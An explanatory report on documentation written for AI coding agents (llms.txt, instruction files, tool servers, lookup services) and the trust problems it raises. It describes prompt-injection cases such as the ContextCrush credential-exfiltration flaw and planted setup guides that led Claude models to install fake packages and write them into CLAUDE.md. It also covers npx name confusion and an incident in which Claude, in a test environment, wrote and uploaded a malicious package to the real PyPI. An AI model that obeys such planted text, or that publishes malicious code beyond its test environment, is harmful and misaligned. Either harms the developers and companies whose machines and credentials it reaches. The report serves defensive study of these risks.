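# Web Content Written for AI Agents: Documentation, Tool Servers and the Question of Trust

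## How text written by others reaches a coding agent

Web content written for AI agents is text that websites, software projects and tool providers publish for language models to read. One example is llms.txt, a Markdown file that gives models a short guide to a website. Another is the instruction file in a software project, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes how an agent should work there. The main readers are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These are language models that can read files and web pages, run commands and edit code to finish a task. Because a coding agent acts on a real computer, a sentence in one of these files can lead it to run a command there.

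The model only takes in and produces text. A program around it, called the harness, does the rest. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context, which is all the text the model has when it decides what to do next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's agent. The harness assembles the context and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. A single user request can take hundreds of these rounds, and each new context begins with an exact copy of the old one. A web page the agent fetched early on therefore stays in the context unless the harness condenses the conversation to save space.

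The agent is meant to follow instructions from its principals, chiefly the user and the company that deploys it. Much of the text in its context comes from neither, yet in Claude Code the agent can run any command that the user could.

### One stream of text

Older software can keep commands apart from data. In SQL, the language of most databases, a developer can send the query separately from the values a visitor typed, and the database will then never execute those values as commands. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, and it infers whether a sentence is an instruction or material to work on. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve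 this problem.

Harnesses label the text they give a model. Codex, for example, gives every item in its first prompt a role, and the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant. But Codex also gathers "user instructions" from several sources and gives them the user role, so they have the same rank as the words the person typed. The labels also have less effect on the model than the ranking suggests. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models identify the speaker largely by how a text sounds.

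There is a mathematical limit here too. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an observer who inspects the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether it came from a trusted source. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible guesser errs at this rate:

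error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the model's representations of the two kinds of text. It is 0 if the representations are identical and 1 if they never overlap. They must overlap at the model's input, because the word "the" becomes the same string of numbers in a user's request and in a stranger's web page. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that they still overlap deeper in the network, where the surrounding words have changed those numbers. Their theorem rules out only perfect separation and leaves open how close to 1 a well-trained model can get. At a distance of 0.98, the guesser would be wrong 1% of the time. The theorem does not apply where a program outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

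Models mix up sources even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 editing tasks. Each message contained a request, a pasted text and then an unrelated remark from the user, such as one about having slept badly. They measured how often the remark ended up in the edited text. When only a line break separated the two, every model made this mistake, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. A blank line did not help. Explicit markers around the pasted text lowered the rate significantly in 19 of the 20 models. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 19.0% to 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-sol from 32.0% to 11.7%. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers brought both models' rates to zero.

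Here the model mistakes the user's words for data, the reverse of the error that worries security researchers. The test also involved chat editing without tools, and both models have successors. Still, the models most often misread remarks that matched the pasted material, such as a code comment after code, and Opus treated 56.0% of these as part of that material. Models seem more likely to attribute text to the wrong source when its wording fits its surroundings, which agrees with what Ye and colleagues found.

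### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer opens the code of a small web shop in Claude Code and types "add payments to this app with library X".

Before the developer types a request, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder, if it is new. It then loads Anthropic's system prompt, the agent's notes from earlier sessions, details of the machine, the names of available tools, one-line descriptions of skills (folders of instructions that the agent loads when a task needs them) and the instruction files. In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, this material takes up about 7,850 tokens, compared with 45 for the user's request, and none of it appears in the terminal. The project's contributors wrote its instruction file, and anyone whose change a maintainer accepted could have altered it. The developer can open the file at any time but may never have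 done so. Loading it runs no command, but its contents influence every command that follows, and Claude Code reloads the file when it condenses a long conversation.

The developer has also connected a tool server, a program that offers an agent tools and data, usually over a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). This one gives access to test accounts at a payment company. The model learns what each tool does and when to use it from descriptions written by the server's operator. The operator can also change these descriptions, even during a session. Bolin notes that MCP servers may change their list of tools while running. Claude Code loads only the tools' names at first and fetches a full definition when a task needs it, while Codex includes the definitions in its first prompt. The server mostly determines what a call to one of its tools may do. Codex's sandbox restricts file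 and network access for its built-in shell tool, but not for MCP tools, which must enforce their own limits. Anthropic reviews connectors before listing them in its directory but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

Next the agent looks up library X. It may land on the official site, written by the library's maintainers, or on a tutorial written by a stranger. Anyone who can publish to the site could have changed the page since, and if the page allows comments, any visitor could have added to it. For most fetches, Claude Code runs a separate model call over the page and passes only that call's answer to the main model. This filters the page somewhat, but a good summary of an installation page would still include the install command. Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* get the page's full text. Claude Code shows the user file reads and command output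 as brief notices in the terminal, and probably shows fetches the same way, since they are also tool calls. Even a reputable channel can deliver unsafe text, and Anthropic warns its customers that a GitHub connector that has passed an audit can still load a poisoned README (a project's introductory file) into the context.

The agent now has an install command and asks the harness to run it. The command installs code written by whoever published the package, who may not be the page's author. The permission mode determines whether the developer sees the command before it runs. In manual mode, Claude Code asks first. In auto mode, now the built-in starting mode in the terminal, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, so the developer may not be asked. Manual mode enforces its boundary around the project folder only by prompting, so a shell command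 that the developer approves can write anywhere the developer's account can. The operating system restricts the command further only if the sandbox is turned on.

The installer's messages then enter the context, along with any package files the agent opens to see how the library works. The publisher wrote all of this. The agent edits the shop's code, runs the tests and reports back. The developer gets the edits and the final report in full, but would have to search for most of the text that led to them.

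### Planted text and honest mistakes

The best-known risk is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its principals. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to the attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user and an outside source that the agent consults. It credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration in 2023. The attacker cannot change the system prompt or the user's request. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) lists emails, web pages, shared documents and comments on the code-hosting site GitHub as places where the attacker can still plant text. In the payments example, an attacker with access to library X's website might add a passage asking agents to send the shop's payment key to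 an outside address.

A page written in good faith can do as much damage as one written by an attacker. A two-year-old page may have an install command that names a version with a known security hole. A setup guide may include a step that empties the database, which is harmless in a new project but ruinous for a shop with customers. An agent that follows such a page is doing what its user wanted, as far as it can tell.

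OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses attacks in terms of a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The scheme also fits honest text, since an outdated page can be a source and a shell can be a sink. OpenAI reports that filters classifying incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. An outdated install command contains no lie for such a filter to detect. Limits on what a command can do apply whether or not the text that prompted it was meant to deceive.

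An agent cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document. If a developer asks for library X, the agent has to follow some page's instructions to install it. How far the agent should follow such instructions is a question of authority, separate from the technical question of how to tell sources apart.

### What agents open in practice

Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, studied how coding agents use documentation in 557 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions that developers chose to share. They extracted 94,813 events from the logs and identified 3,033 interactions with documentation by file path, using a language model to classify paths their rules could not place. Of these interactions, 60.5% involved files that exist because of agents: 35.4% involved instruction files and 25.1% involved working notes, the plans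 and logs that agents write for their own use. README files accounted for 6.5%, and API references, which list a library's functions and how to call them, accounted for 1.3%, or 40 events.

The 60.5% figure counts writing as well as reading. Among events in which an agent only consulted a document, the agent-facing share was 57.4% and API references reached 2.3%. The sample deliberately includes extra sessions from less common agents. When Gao and Chen reweighted for this, the agent-facing share fell to 55.1% overall and 50.1% among consultations. No human checked the language model's labels, which the working-notes category depends on.

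More important for the question of trust, the logs cover only files inside the project, so the study gives no estimate for web documentation. These figures don't count an agent reading the API reference on a library's website, so the 1.3% is not evidence that agents ignore such references. The study also undercounts instruction files. The harness loads them at the start of a session, but the study counts them only when the agent opens or edits them again, so their real reach is larger than 35.4% suggests.

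Agents ran a test within three events of consulting a document 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in the same sessions, and the gap remained after adjusting for the stage of the task. Three events is a short window, and agents may well run tests later, but Gao and Chen found no sequence in which an agent explicitly checked code against documentation.

Agents also write documents nearly as often as they read them (1,401 edits and new documents against 1,615 consultations). A second dataset covers 33,097 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents, of which 692 changed an AGENTS.md file and 362 changed a CLAUDE.md file. An earlier agent may therefore have written an instruction file while it had other people's text in its context. A bad command from a web page could then end up in a file that every later session loads before the user types anything. The study did not look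 for this.

### The surfaces compared

A trust surface is a place where text from someone other than a principal enters the agent's context and can change what the agent does. The table lists the main ones for a coding agent. The last column describes what a user typically sees in Claude Code's terminal without looking further, though the user can open most of these texts directly.

| Surface | Usual author | When it enters the context | What the user sees |
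|---|---|---|---|
| Web documentation | The library's maintainers, or whoever published the page the agent found | When the agent fetches the page during a task | At most a brief notice of the fetch |
| Packages | Whoever published the package | As installer output, and when the agent opens the package's files | The command and a short result; file reads as one line |
| Instruction files | The project's contributors, the user, or an earlier agent | Before the first request; rules for particular folders load when the agent reads a matching file | Nothing at the start; one line when a folder rule loads |
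| Skills | The skill's publisher, or the user | A one-line description at the start; the full text when the agent or user invokes the skill | Nothing at the start; a brief notice when the user invokes one |
| Tool descriptions | The tool server's operator | Names at the start and full definitions on demand in Claude Code; definitions in the first prompt in Codex | Nothing at the start |
| Issues and comments | On a public project, almost anyone with an account on the hosting site | When the agent retrieves them with a command or through a tool server | A brief notice of the call, without the full text |

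## llms.txt and other documentation published for agents

Web documentation increasingly comes in a second version meant for agents. The best-known form is llms.txt, which Jeremy Howard proposed in */llms.txt* (2024). The file is written in Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings, links and lists) and contains some background on the site and links to the pages a language model would need. Howard reasoned that a program can't easily work out which of a site's pages belong in a model's context, while the site's authors already know.

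### The format

Suppose the maintainers of library X, the payments library from the earlier example, write an llms.txt file. It could look like this:

```
# Library X

> A Python library for taking card payments in small web shops.

Version 3 changed the setup steps. Guides for version 2 no longer work.

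## Docs

- [Quick start](/docs/quickstart.md): Install the library and take a test payment
- [API reference](/docs/api.md): Every function and its arguments

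## Optional

- [Release history](/docs/history.md): Changes since version 1
```

The format requires only a title. A one-paragraph summary, free text without headings, and sections of links with optional notes can follow. In the 2024 version, the "Optional" heading marked a section that tools could skip to save space when they pasted the linked pages into a model's context. In August 2026 Howard revised the proposal as *The /llms.txt file, v2*. It no longer includes those tools, and "Optional" is now only a convention. Howard instead expects an agent to open or search the file and then fetch the links it needs.

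The revision also settled which pages a file covers. A file at /docs/llms.txt covers everything under /docs/, and where two files overlap, agents should use the more specific one. This lets people who control only part of a site, such as a project's pages on GitHub, publish a guide, so the guide on a shared site may come from someone other than the site's owner. Neither version of the proposal includes a way to sign the file or check who wrote it.

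An llms.txt file is a guide for an agent that is already visiting a site to answer a question. It contains no permissions, unlike the similarly named robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers may visit. Reputable crawlers respect robots.txt.

Howard also asks sites to serve a clean Markdown copy of each useful page, usually at the same address with ".md" added. Ordinary web pages surround their text with menus, adverts and scripts, which use up tokens and are hard to strip out cleanly. The 2026 revision adds standard links from a page to its Markdown copy and to the llms.txt file that covers it, so agents don't have to guess the addresses. Human visitors rarely open the Markdown copy, and the proposal includes no way to check that it matches the page they see.

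Some sites also put the full text of their main pages into one file, llms-full.txt. specification.website's */llms-full.txt* (2026) recommends this for small sites and warns that it is costly for large ones. The page cites Howard's proposal as its source, but neither version of the proposal defines llms-full.txt. The 2024 version mentions only a similar file, llms-ctx-full.txt, which one software project built from its own links.

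### How many sites publish the file, and who reads it

Three large studies put the share of sites with an llms.txt file at between 2% and 28%. The lowest figure comes from HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025), a chapter of its yearly Web Almanac, and the highest from Linehan's *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (2026), a study by Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving a site's position in search results. Common Crawl, which archives the web, reports a figure between these in *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). It also cites an estimate from the search-analytics company Sistrix that under 0.005% of all websites have the file.

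| Study | Sites sampled | Date | What counted as a file | Share with llms.txt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive | Sites in its general web crawl | 2025 | A valid file | 2.1% |
| Common Crawl | Mostly a random sample of hosts its crawler had recently fetched without problems | July 2026 | A successful response with a text body | 11.72% |
| Linehan | 137,210 domains that use Ahrefs Web Analytics | May 2026 | A successful response in Markdown, with error pages screened out | 28% |

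The main difference is who was sampled. Ahrefs customers know more about search and web technology than most site owners do, so Linehan treats 28% as an upper bound. Common Crawl's sample is much broader, though it leaves out hosts its crawler cannot reach. It also deliberately includes 27,394 hosts where earlier crawls had found the file. Even if all of them returned text, excluding them would lower the rate only to about 11.2%.

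A decision by Wix, a company that builds and hosts websites, may explain a good part of the rise since 2025. Wix now generates an llms.txt file for every site it runs, and these make up 41% of the files Common Crawl collected. Without them, the 11.72% would be nearer 7%. HTTP Archive's breakdown for 2025 doesn't include Wix and lists only two plugins for WordPress, the most common website software.

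Linehan found that 97% of the roughly 38,000 files received no requests in May 2026. The figure covers only that month, though people often repeat it as "never requested". The other 3% received about 22,000 requests, and bots made 96% of them. Tools that audit sites for search engines were the largest group, with 21.7% of all requests. AI agents and the services built for them made 10.5%, or 2,302 requests. No AI bot requested a file that did not exist, which suggests that agents fetch llms.txt only when a link, an index or a user points them to it. The links in Howard's revision could change that, but the revision came out three months after Linehan's data.

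A small experiment produced results consistent with the logs. According to *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (2026), Borysenko gave 15 AI tools the address of a page on one site, three times each, and none requested llms.txt on its own. The paper also warns against combining publication and request figures into a single funnel, because the studies sampled different things. For instance, multiplying Common Crawl's 11.72% by Linehan's 3% would not give the share of websites whose file gets read.

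Howard, by contrast, wrote in the revision notes, *Changes* (2026), that coding agents use the files reliably, but gave no measurements. Both accounts could be true if agents read the files mainly on software documentation sites. Linehan found that Claude Code fetched the files more often than any AI search or assistant bot did, but left open whether its requests went mainly to developer documentation. Server logs also omit agents that get documentation from a lookup service, because those agents never contact the original site.

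Google tells site owners in its search guidance that they do not need an llms.txt file, but Lighthouse, the site-auditing tool in its Chrome browser, checks for one. Search Engine Journal's *Llms.txt V2 Adds Formal Markdown Linking For AI Agents* reports that the August revision did not change either position. Lighthouse marks a missing file as "not applicable", so its check is weak evidence that agents use the file.

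On most sites, almost nothing reads llms.txt. The file is still a security concern because coding agents, which can run commands, are prominent among the few AI systems that read it.

### What the files contain

Common Crawl then analysed the contents of 584,107 non-empty files. It had tried 6.6 million addresses, counting both llms.txt and llms-full.txt, and 69.8% returned "not found". About 40% of the successful responses were ordinary web pages, often because a site sends its home application for any unknown address. Another 10.6% were robots.txt files served under the wrong name.

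Software generated most of the remaining files. Common Crawl classed 68.27% of the files as templated because they either contained a generator's signature or were identical to others once it had removed titles, links and other site-specific details. Two Wix templates account for 30.5% of the collection. They are also the reason 44.87% of all files mention the Model Context Protocol, because Wix inserts a line pointing agents to a tool server they can call instead of reading the pages.

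About half of the files have the full structure that Howard described, but far fewer serve its purpose. Only 32.94% include a note on any link, and 22.56% have no links. The All in One SEO plugin produces files with a median of 138 links and no summary. GoDaddy's template for parked domains (registered names with no real site) passes every structural test, but it has no links and only advertises the domain for sale. Common Crawl's full report, *What is actually inside llms.txt*, gives a median file length of 737 tokens and a maximum of 3.3 million.

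Some publishers use llms.txt to set rules. Common Crawl found policy language, such as rate limits and copyright notices, in 6.59% of files, though the format does not provide for it. In 32 files, the publisher said that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, was not welcome. Common Crawl was able to check 31 of these against the sites' robots.txt files. None of the robots.txt files blocked CCBot entirely, though eleven excluded a few paths.

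The clearest case is proform.com, a fitness company's site. Its llms.txt has a section on the status of its robots.txt as of June 2026, which lists CCBot as blocked. The actual robots.txt doesn't mention CCBot and allows all crawlers. An agent asked about the site's policy would probably quote llms.txt and give the wrong answer. The error may not have been deliberate. Someone apparently wrote a description of the policy that either went out of date or was never accurate. An install command copied into llms.txt can go out of date in the same way.

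In 2026, the blog ai.rud.is checked the sites of 100 cybersecurity companies and found that 34 served a real llms.txt file. The file from A10 Networks contained another honest mistake. It sent agents to a password-protected test copy of the company's website, which revealed the copy's address to anyone who read the file.

Deliberate attacks were much harder to find. Common Crawl searched for phrases typical of prompt injection and sorted the matches by severity. It found 3,793 files with mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, and 102 with promotional instructions, such as always to recommend the owner's product. Ten files matched the most severe patterns. Common Crawl read all ten and judged four to be genuine:

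- a bug-bounty researcher's trap, clearly labelled as such
- a request that the reader act as a catgirl
- a joke about poisoning crawler logs
- a supposed training policy that told the model to behave like a dog and to fetch a second file

Technically skilled people had placed all four on purpose, apparently to make a point. The other six were false alarms. Three came from a blog and a software manual that contained the search markers because they explained how models work. The other three happened to contain a common phrase.

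Common Crawl describes its abuse counts as lower bounds. A list of phrases catches only attacks that use those phrases, so it would miss a planted sentence that reads like ordinary documentation, and nobody knows what share of attacks it missed. Phrase lists can also overcount. An early version of the gambling list flagged a Danish castle because "slot" is Danish for castle. The analysis covers a single crawl, so it can't show a trend, and it leaves out the 519,484 responses that servers labelled as web pages, some of which may have been real files. Still, four crude injections in 584,107 files is a low number, and a phrase search should be best at catching crude phrasing.

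A filter also can't simply reject every file that contains instructions. ai.rud.is praises Ping Identity, a security company, for telling agents to use its customer stories as commercial evidence but not as implementation guidance. Delinea, another security company, has a section of instructions asking agents to prefer Markdown pages. These instructions are good documentation, even though their form resembles the mild steering that Common Crawl counted.

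### Who would notice a change

A harmless llms.txt file can become harmful if someone edits it. On 11 June 2026 webhosting.today (2026), a trade publication, checked 736 companies in the hosting industry. It got a definite result for 589 and found an llms.txt file at 110. None of the 110 signed the file or published a checksum, a short code that changes whenever the text does. Only eight linked to it from robots.txt. Nine files were larger than 150 KB, and the largest was 727 KB, far more than anyone is likely to reread.

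The publication concluded that no company had a control that would detect tampering. Its evidence for this is weaker than its evidence on signatures, which anyone can check from outside. It reviewed the documentation of three security vendors, Wordfence, Patchstack and Sucuri, and found no mention of scanning the contents of llms.txt. A company could still track changes privately, for example by keeping the file in version control. But there are signs of neglect, such as Oracle's robots.txt, which pointed to a nonexistent llms.txt throughout the publication's measurements.

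Many of these companies did not write the file themselves. Three WordPress plugins, which together have more than 17 million installations, generated 28 of the 110. Anyone who gained control of a plugin's updates could add the same sentence to thousands of sites at once. Attackers have already spread code this way. In June 2024 the new owner of polyfill.io, which supplied scripts to other websites, sent malicious redirects through more than 100,000 sites. Scanners detected that attack because it was code, whereas a false support number or a link to a fake migration tool is ordinary text. The publication knew of no case of tampering with an llms.txt file, and the four injections in Common Crawl's later crawl do not look like tampering either.

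### When documentation helps an agent

The best recent evidence on whether agents benefit from documentation concerns descriptions of code inside a project. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) wrote three small programs whose intended behaviour appeared only in an accompanying description. One program decided who could access a resource. Its code applied the first matching rule, but according to the description, rules have priorities and a refusal overrides a permission of equal priority. They asked a small Gemini model to add a function that followed the intended behaviour. The model failed all three attempts on each program without the description and succeeded every time with it. A description that only restated readable code made no difference.

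The source of the description also mattered. OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for coding agents, correctly reported that the access program applied its rules in order. But the maintainers wanted different behavior, and OpenWiki couldn't document that intention because the code didn't show it. A model given OpenWiki's documentation failed all four attempts.

Arman and Molybog then tested real bug reports. They removed the relevant source file and asked the model to rebuild it with the bug fixed. The rebuilt file passed 8% of the tests on average with the report alone, and 71% with a description from their best prompt. When the agent could read the source, the description no longer helped. On 58 tasks, the agent fixed 33 with the bug report alone and 29 with a short description added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a set of 15 tasks, a full-length description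 cut the number of fixes from nine to four. They suggest that a complete description leads the agent to rewrite a file that needed only a small repair.

These results do not rule out a modest benefit. Arman and Molybog argue that their test could detect an improvement because extra context raised the number of solved tasks from 14 to 15 out of 29 in one run. But in another run their own description raised it from 15 to 16 out of 32, and they treat that as no effect. If a one-task gain counts as no effect in the second run, it can't show that the test was sensitive in the first. The programs they wrote by hand were also few and simple.

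They did not test web documentation, but their distinction suggests that it should be most useful when an agent has little ability to check it against the code. An agent that calls a payment company's service cannot read the code on the company's servers, so it depends on what the company has written. If an open-source library is already installed on the developer's machine, the agent can often read the code itself. If so, false documentation would also do the most harm where the agent is least able to check it.

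### Lookup services

An agent can query a service that collects documentation from many libraries instead of visiting each library's site. One such service is Context7, operated by Upstash. The developer connects it as a tool server, the agent names a library, and Context7 returns stored extracts from that library's documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* put Context7's downloads at more than 8 million.

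Anyone can submit a code repository or website to Context7, so the service has to decide what to trust. According to Shannon's *Quality and Safety in Context7*, each library gets a benchmark score for how well its documentation answers typical questions, and a trust score. For a repository, the trust score draws on signals such as the account's age, followers and stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). Both scores affect which library the agent sees first. To guard against outdated pages, the service also discards old versions unless the owner asks to keep them. Upstash adds that its own detection model scans each extract for prompt injection before storing it.

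The trust score mostly measures popularity and activity. An owner can get a "verified" mark just by claiming the library, so the mark helps show who controls an entry but not whether its text is safe.

In early 2026 researchers at Noma Labs disclosed a way around these checks, which they called ContextCrush. Context7 let a library's maintainers add custom instructions for AI tools. When an agent asked only for the library's documentation, Context7 sent these instructions with it, unfiltered. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected and describes how an attacker could use the instructions to send a developer's stored credentials to an outside service. Upstash released a fix on 23 February 2026.

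A month later, Mickey Shmueli tested a similar weakness in Context Hub, a documentation collection introduced by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Contributors propose documents on GitHub, maintainers accept them and agents fetch the accepted versions. *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, on LAP Blog, describes a test with two false setup guides, one for the payment service Stripe and one for the banking service Plaid. Each required a nonexistent software package and included an instruction to record that requirement in CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file. Shmueli served the guides from a local disk and never uploaded them. Claude Code ran 240 times, 80 with each of three models.

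| Model | Added the false package to the project's dependencies | Wrote it into CLAUDE.md | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

In some runs, Sonnet told the user that the package looked suspicious but added it anyway. The CLAUDE.md column matters most for later work, because every new session in the project would load a false requirement written to that instruction file. Even Opus, which never added the package to the dependencies, put it in CLAUDE.md in 15 of its 40 Stripe runs. Gao and Chen did not examine this route from web page to instruction file.

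The conditions favoured the attack. The system prompt told the agent always to use Context Hub and to follow the setup steps it found there, and all three models date from March 2026 or earlier. No real maintainer had to approve the guides, although Shmueli noted that Context Hub accepted documentation changes within hours while three proposed security fixes waited without review. Shmueli also develops a competing service. These conditions are less likely to explain the differences between the models, since all three received the same guides and instructions.

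If an llms.txt file refers to a package that does not exist, somebody could register the name and use it to distribute harmful code. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026) reports that researchers found unclaimed references of this kind in llms.txt files on 120 domains.

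## Packages that documentation tells agents to install

An unclaimed package name is dangerous because anyone can register it. Package registries are public services that store reusable code under unique names. The main ones are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and both give a name to whoever registers it first. An install command usually contains little more than the package name, so it fetches whatever the current owner has published. Many packages also include scripts that the installer runs immediately, before a developer or an agent has opened any of the files.

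npm does refuse some names. Under npm's *New package moniker rules*, nobody can publish a name that matches an existing one apart from punctuation, so "reactnative" is unavailable because "react-native" exists. Publishers can also put their packages under a scope, a prefix such as @clerk that belongs to one account. But SafeDep's *npm Scope Squatting* points out that scopes also go to the first person who asks, and that npm does not check trademarks. The rule on similar names is no help when a name resembles nothing in the registry.

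### How npx runs code from outside the project

A package can provide commands, and their names can differ from the package's. npx, a tool that comes with npm, runs these commands. It looks first among the packages already in the project. If the command isn't there, npx treats the command's name as a package name, downloads that package from the registry and runs it. The download goes into a cache outside the project, so the package never appears in the project's list of dependencies. Lupin & Holmes' *npx Used Confusion and It’s Super Effective* (2026) calls attacks on this behaviour "npx confusion".

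Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, came across the problem in July 2025 while trying out MikroORM, a database library. Eriksen recounts in *npx Confusion* that the library's documentation gave the command `npx mikro-orm-esm`, which failed because no package had that name. If a stranger had registered that name, the command would have run the stranger's code. npx asks before it downloads a package, but the prompt shows only the name and version, not the publisher or date. When there is no interactive terminal, as is common when an agent runs a command, npm assumes the answer is yes.

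Eriksen began registering such names before attackers could, starting with 14 and reaching 128 by January 2026. Over seven months they had 121,539 downloads. Some of these came from security scanners and mirrors, which download every new version of any package 60 to 100 times. The 14 names that Eriksen lists individually account for 108,161 downloads. The other 114 averaged about 117 each, barely more than scanners and mirrors would produce. The real demand was concentrated in a few names. One, openapi-generator-cli, had 3,994 downloads in a single week.

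npm has known about the behaviour for some time. SafeDep reports that a researcher documented it in August 2024 and that npm rejected the report as "consistent with documented expectations".

### The August 2026 scan

Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli start-up, searched llms.txt and llms-full.txt files for unregistered package and domain names. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes Ars Technica's report of the results. The researchers checked 6,214 working domains owned by big technology firms, defence contractors and members of the Fortune 500, and found 8,265 files. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site, pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain (about 1.5% of the files and 1.9% of the domains). Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, reports that the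 120 files contained 227 install commands.

According to TechRadar, a company can end up publishing such a name because someone copied it incorrectly, the package was renamed, or a model wrote the documentation and made the name up. Web addresses can also become outdated. Some install commands download a script from a website and run it, so if the company lets the domain lapse, the next owner controls the script.

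Hertz contrasts this with prompt injection. Here a company can write the instruction in good faith in its own documentation, and the same text becomes harmful only when a stranger claims the name it refers to.

Published accounts disagree on some of the figures. *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* (Tom's Hardware) and *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), a Japanese article that summarises Hertz's findings at length, both give 8,565 files instead of 8,265. One number is probably a misprint, but the difference matters little because the larger total would put the share of faulty files at 1.4%. Both articles also report 237 free references, against Heaton's 227 install commands. These figures can both be right, because the 237 includes domains and subdomains as well as package names.

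The 1.9% is probably a share of the sites that publish such files, not of company sites in general. If no domain had more than one file of each kind, at least 4,133 of the 6,214 domains, or two thirds, had a file. That is far above the 28% that Linehan treated as an upper bound. 三村 gives a starting list of about 15,000 companies, so the 6,214 may be just the domains where the researchers found a file. Fortune 500 companies are probably a small part of the sample, because 37 of them had a file in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Only 7.4% of Fortune 500 have an llms.txt file, study finds*.

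The researchers then registered a handful of the free names and published harmless test packages under them. When a computer installed one, the package contacted the researchers' server and reported the chain of programs that had started the install. The first callback came from a Fortune 500 company, within four minutes according to Tom's Hardware and 三村, and within an hour according to Schneier. 三村 explains the difference by noting that a second Fortune 500 company followed within the hour. A few dozen more callbacks came from other large companies and from start-ups. The chains included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research.

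These companies' computers installed the packages, but their own llms.txt files may have been fine. Hertz has not named the companies. According to 三村, some are still making fixes, and the test packages stole no data and left nothing running.

### The Clerk case

A scan for unregistered package names misses those that a stranger has already registered, which are the more urgent danger. The researchers also found one of these, involving Clerk, a company that provides sign-in and user accounts for web applications.

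Clerk's documentation describes a plugin, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`, that finds pages in a project where a sign-in check is missing. The plugin includes a command that adds the missing checks. The page told readers to install the plugin and then, much further down, to run the command with `npx clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`.

For anyone who followed the steps in order, npx found the command inside the plugin. If an agent skipped to the command, or ran it in a folder without the plugin, npx would instead request a package from the registry called clerk-next-fix-auth-protection, a name that someone other than Clerk had registered.

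OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, dates from 24 July 2026. The package it describes had no working code, but during installation it sent the user's name, the computer's name, the current folder and the time to an outside address. The entry classes it as a reconnaissance probe. It lists no victims and does not identify the publisher, who could have been preparing an attack or hunting for a bug bounty. Pandex's own test packages also reported back when installed. The package's name exactly matched the one in Clerk's documentation, although the entry calls it a typosquat, meaning a name chosen to catch typing errors.

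Clerk has since changed the command to this:

```
npx --package @clerk/eslint-plugin clerk-next-fix-auth-protection
```

The added part specifies the package the command must come from, and only Clerk can publish under the @clerk scope. The new command protects anyone who reads the current page, but an agent that reads a stored copy could still find the old command.

### What the callbacks prove

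A callback is stronger evidence than a download because it shows that the code ran, but it does not show that anyone wanted the package. Security companies install new packages automatically to see what they do, as happened in an incident that Anthropic documented. According to Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Claude was working in a test environment when it found a document that told developers to install a Python package missing from PyPI. Claude wrote a malicious package with that name, set up an email address and an account, and uploaded it to the real registry. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded it, including a security company's scanner, which ran the code. Claude came up with the attack itself, so exploiting a stale name no longer requires a human to think of it.

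Hertz's process records largely rule out scanners as an explanation for the callbacks. A scanner would not normally start an install through Claude or Codex, so if an agent appears in the process chain, it almost certainly ran the command. But the report that Schneier quotes does not give the number of callbacks that involved an agent.

The first callback, after four minutes, also came oddly early. Installs at that rate would have produced 360 callbacks a day, but the researchers received only a few dozen in total. The early callback may have been luck, or it may have come from an automated job that kept retrying a broken install or from a corporate scanner that reacts to new packages.

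The records list the programs that led to the install, but not the text in the model's context, so they can't show where the agent got the package's name. The agent could have found it in llms.txt, on an ordinary documentation page or in a README, or remembered it from training, or the user could have typed it. The list of programs also can't show whether a developer approved the command.

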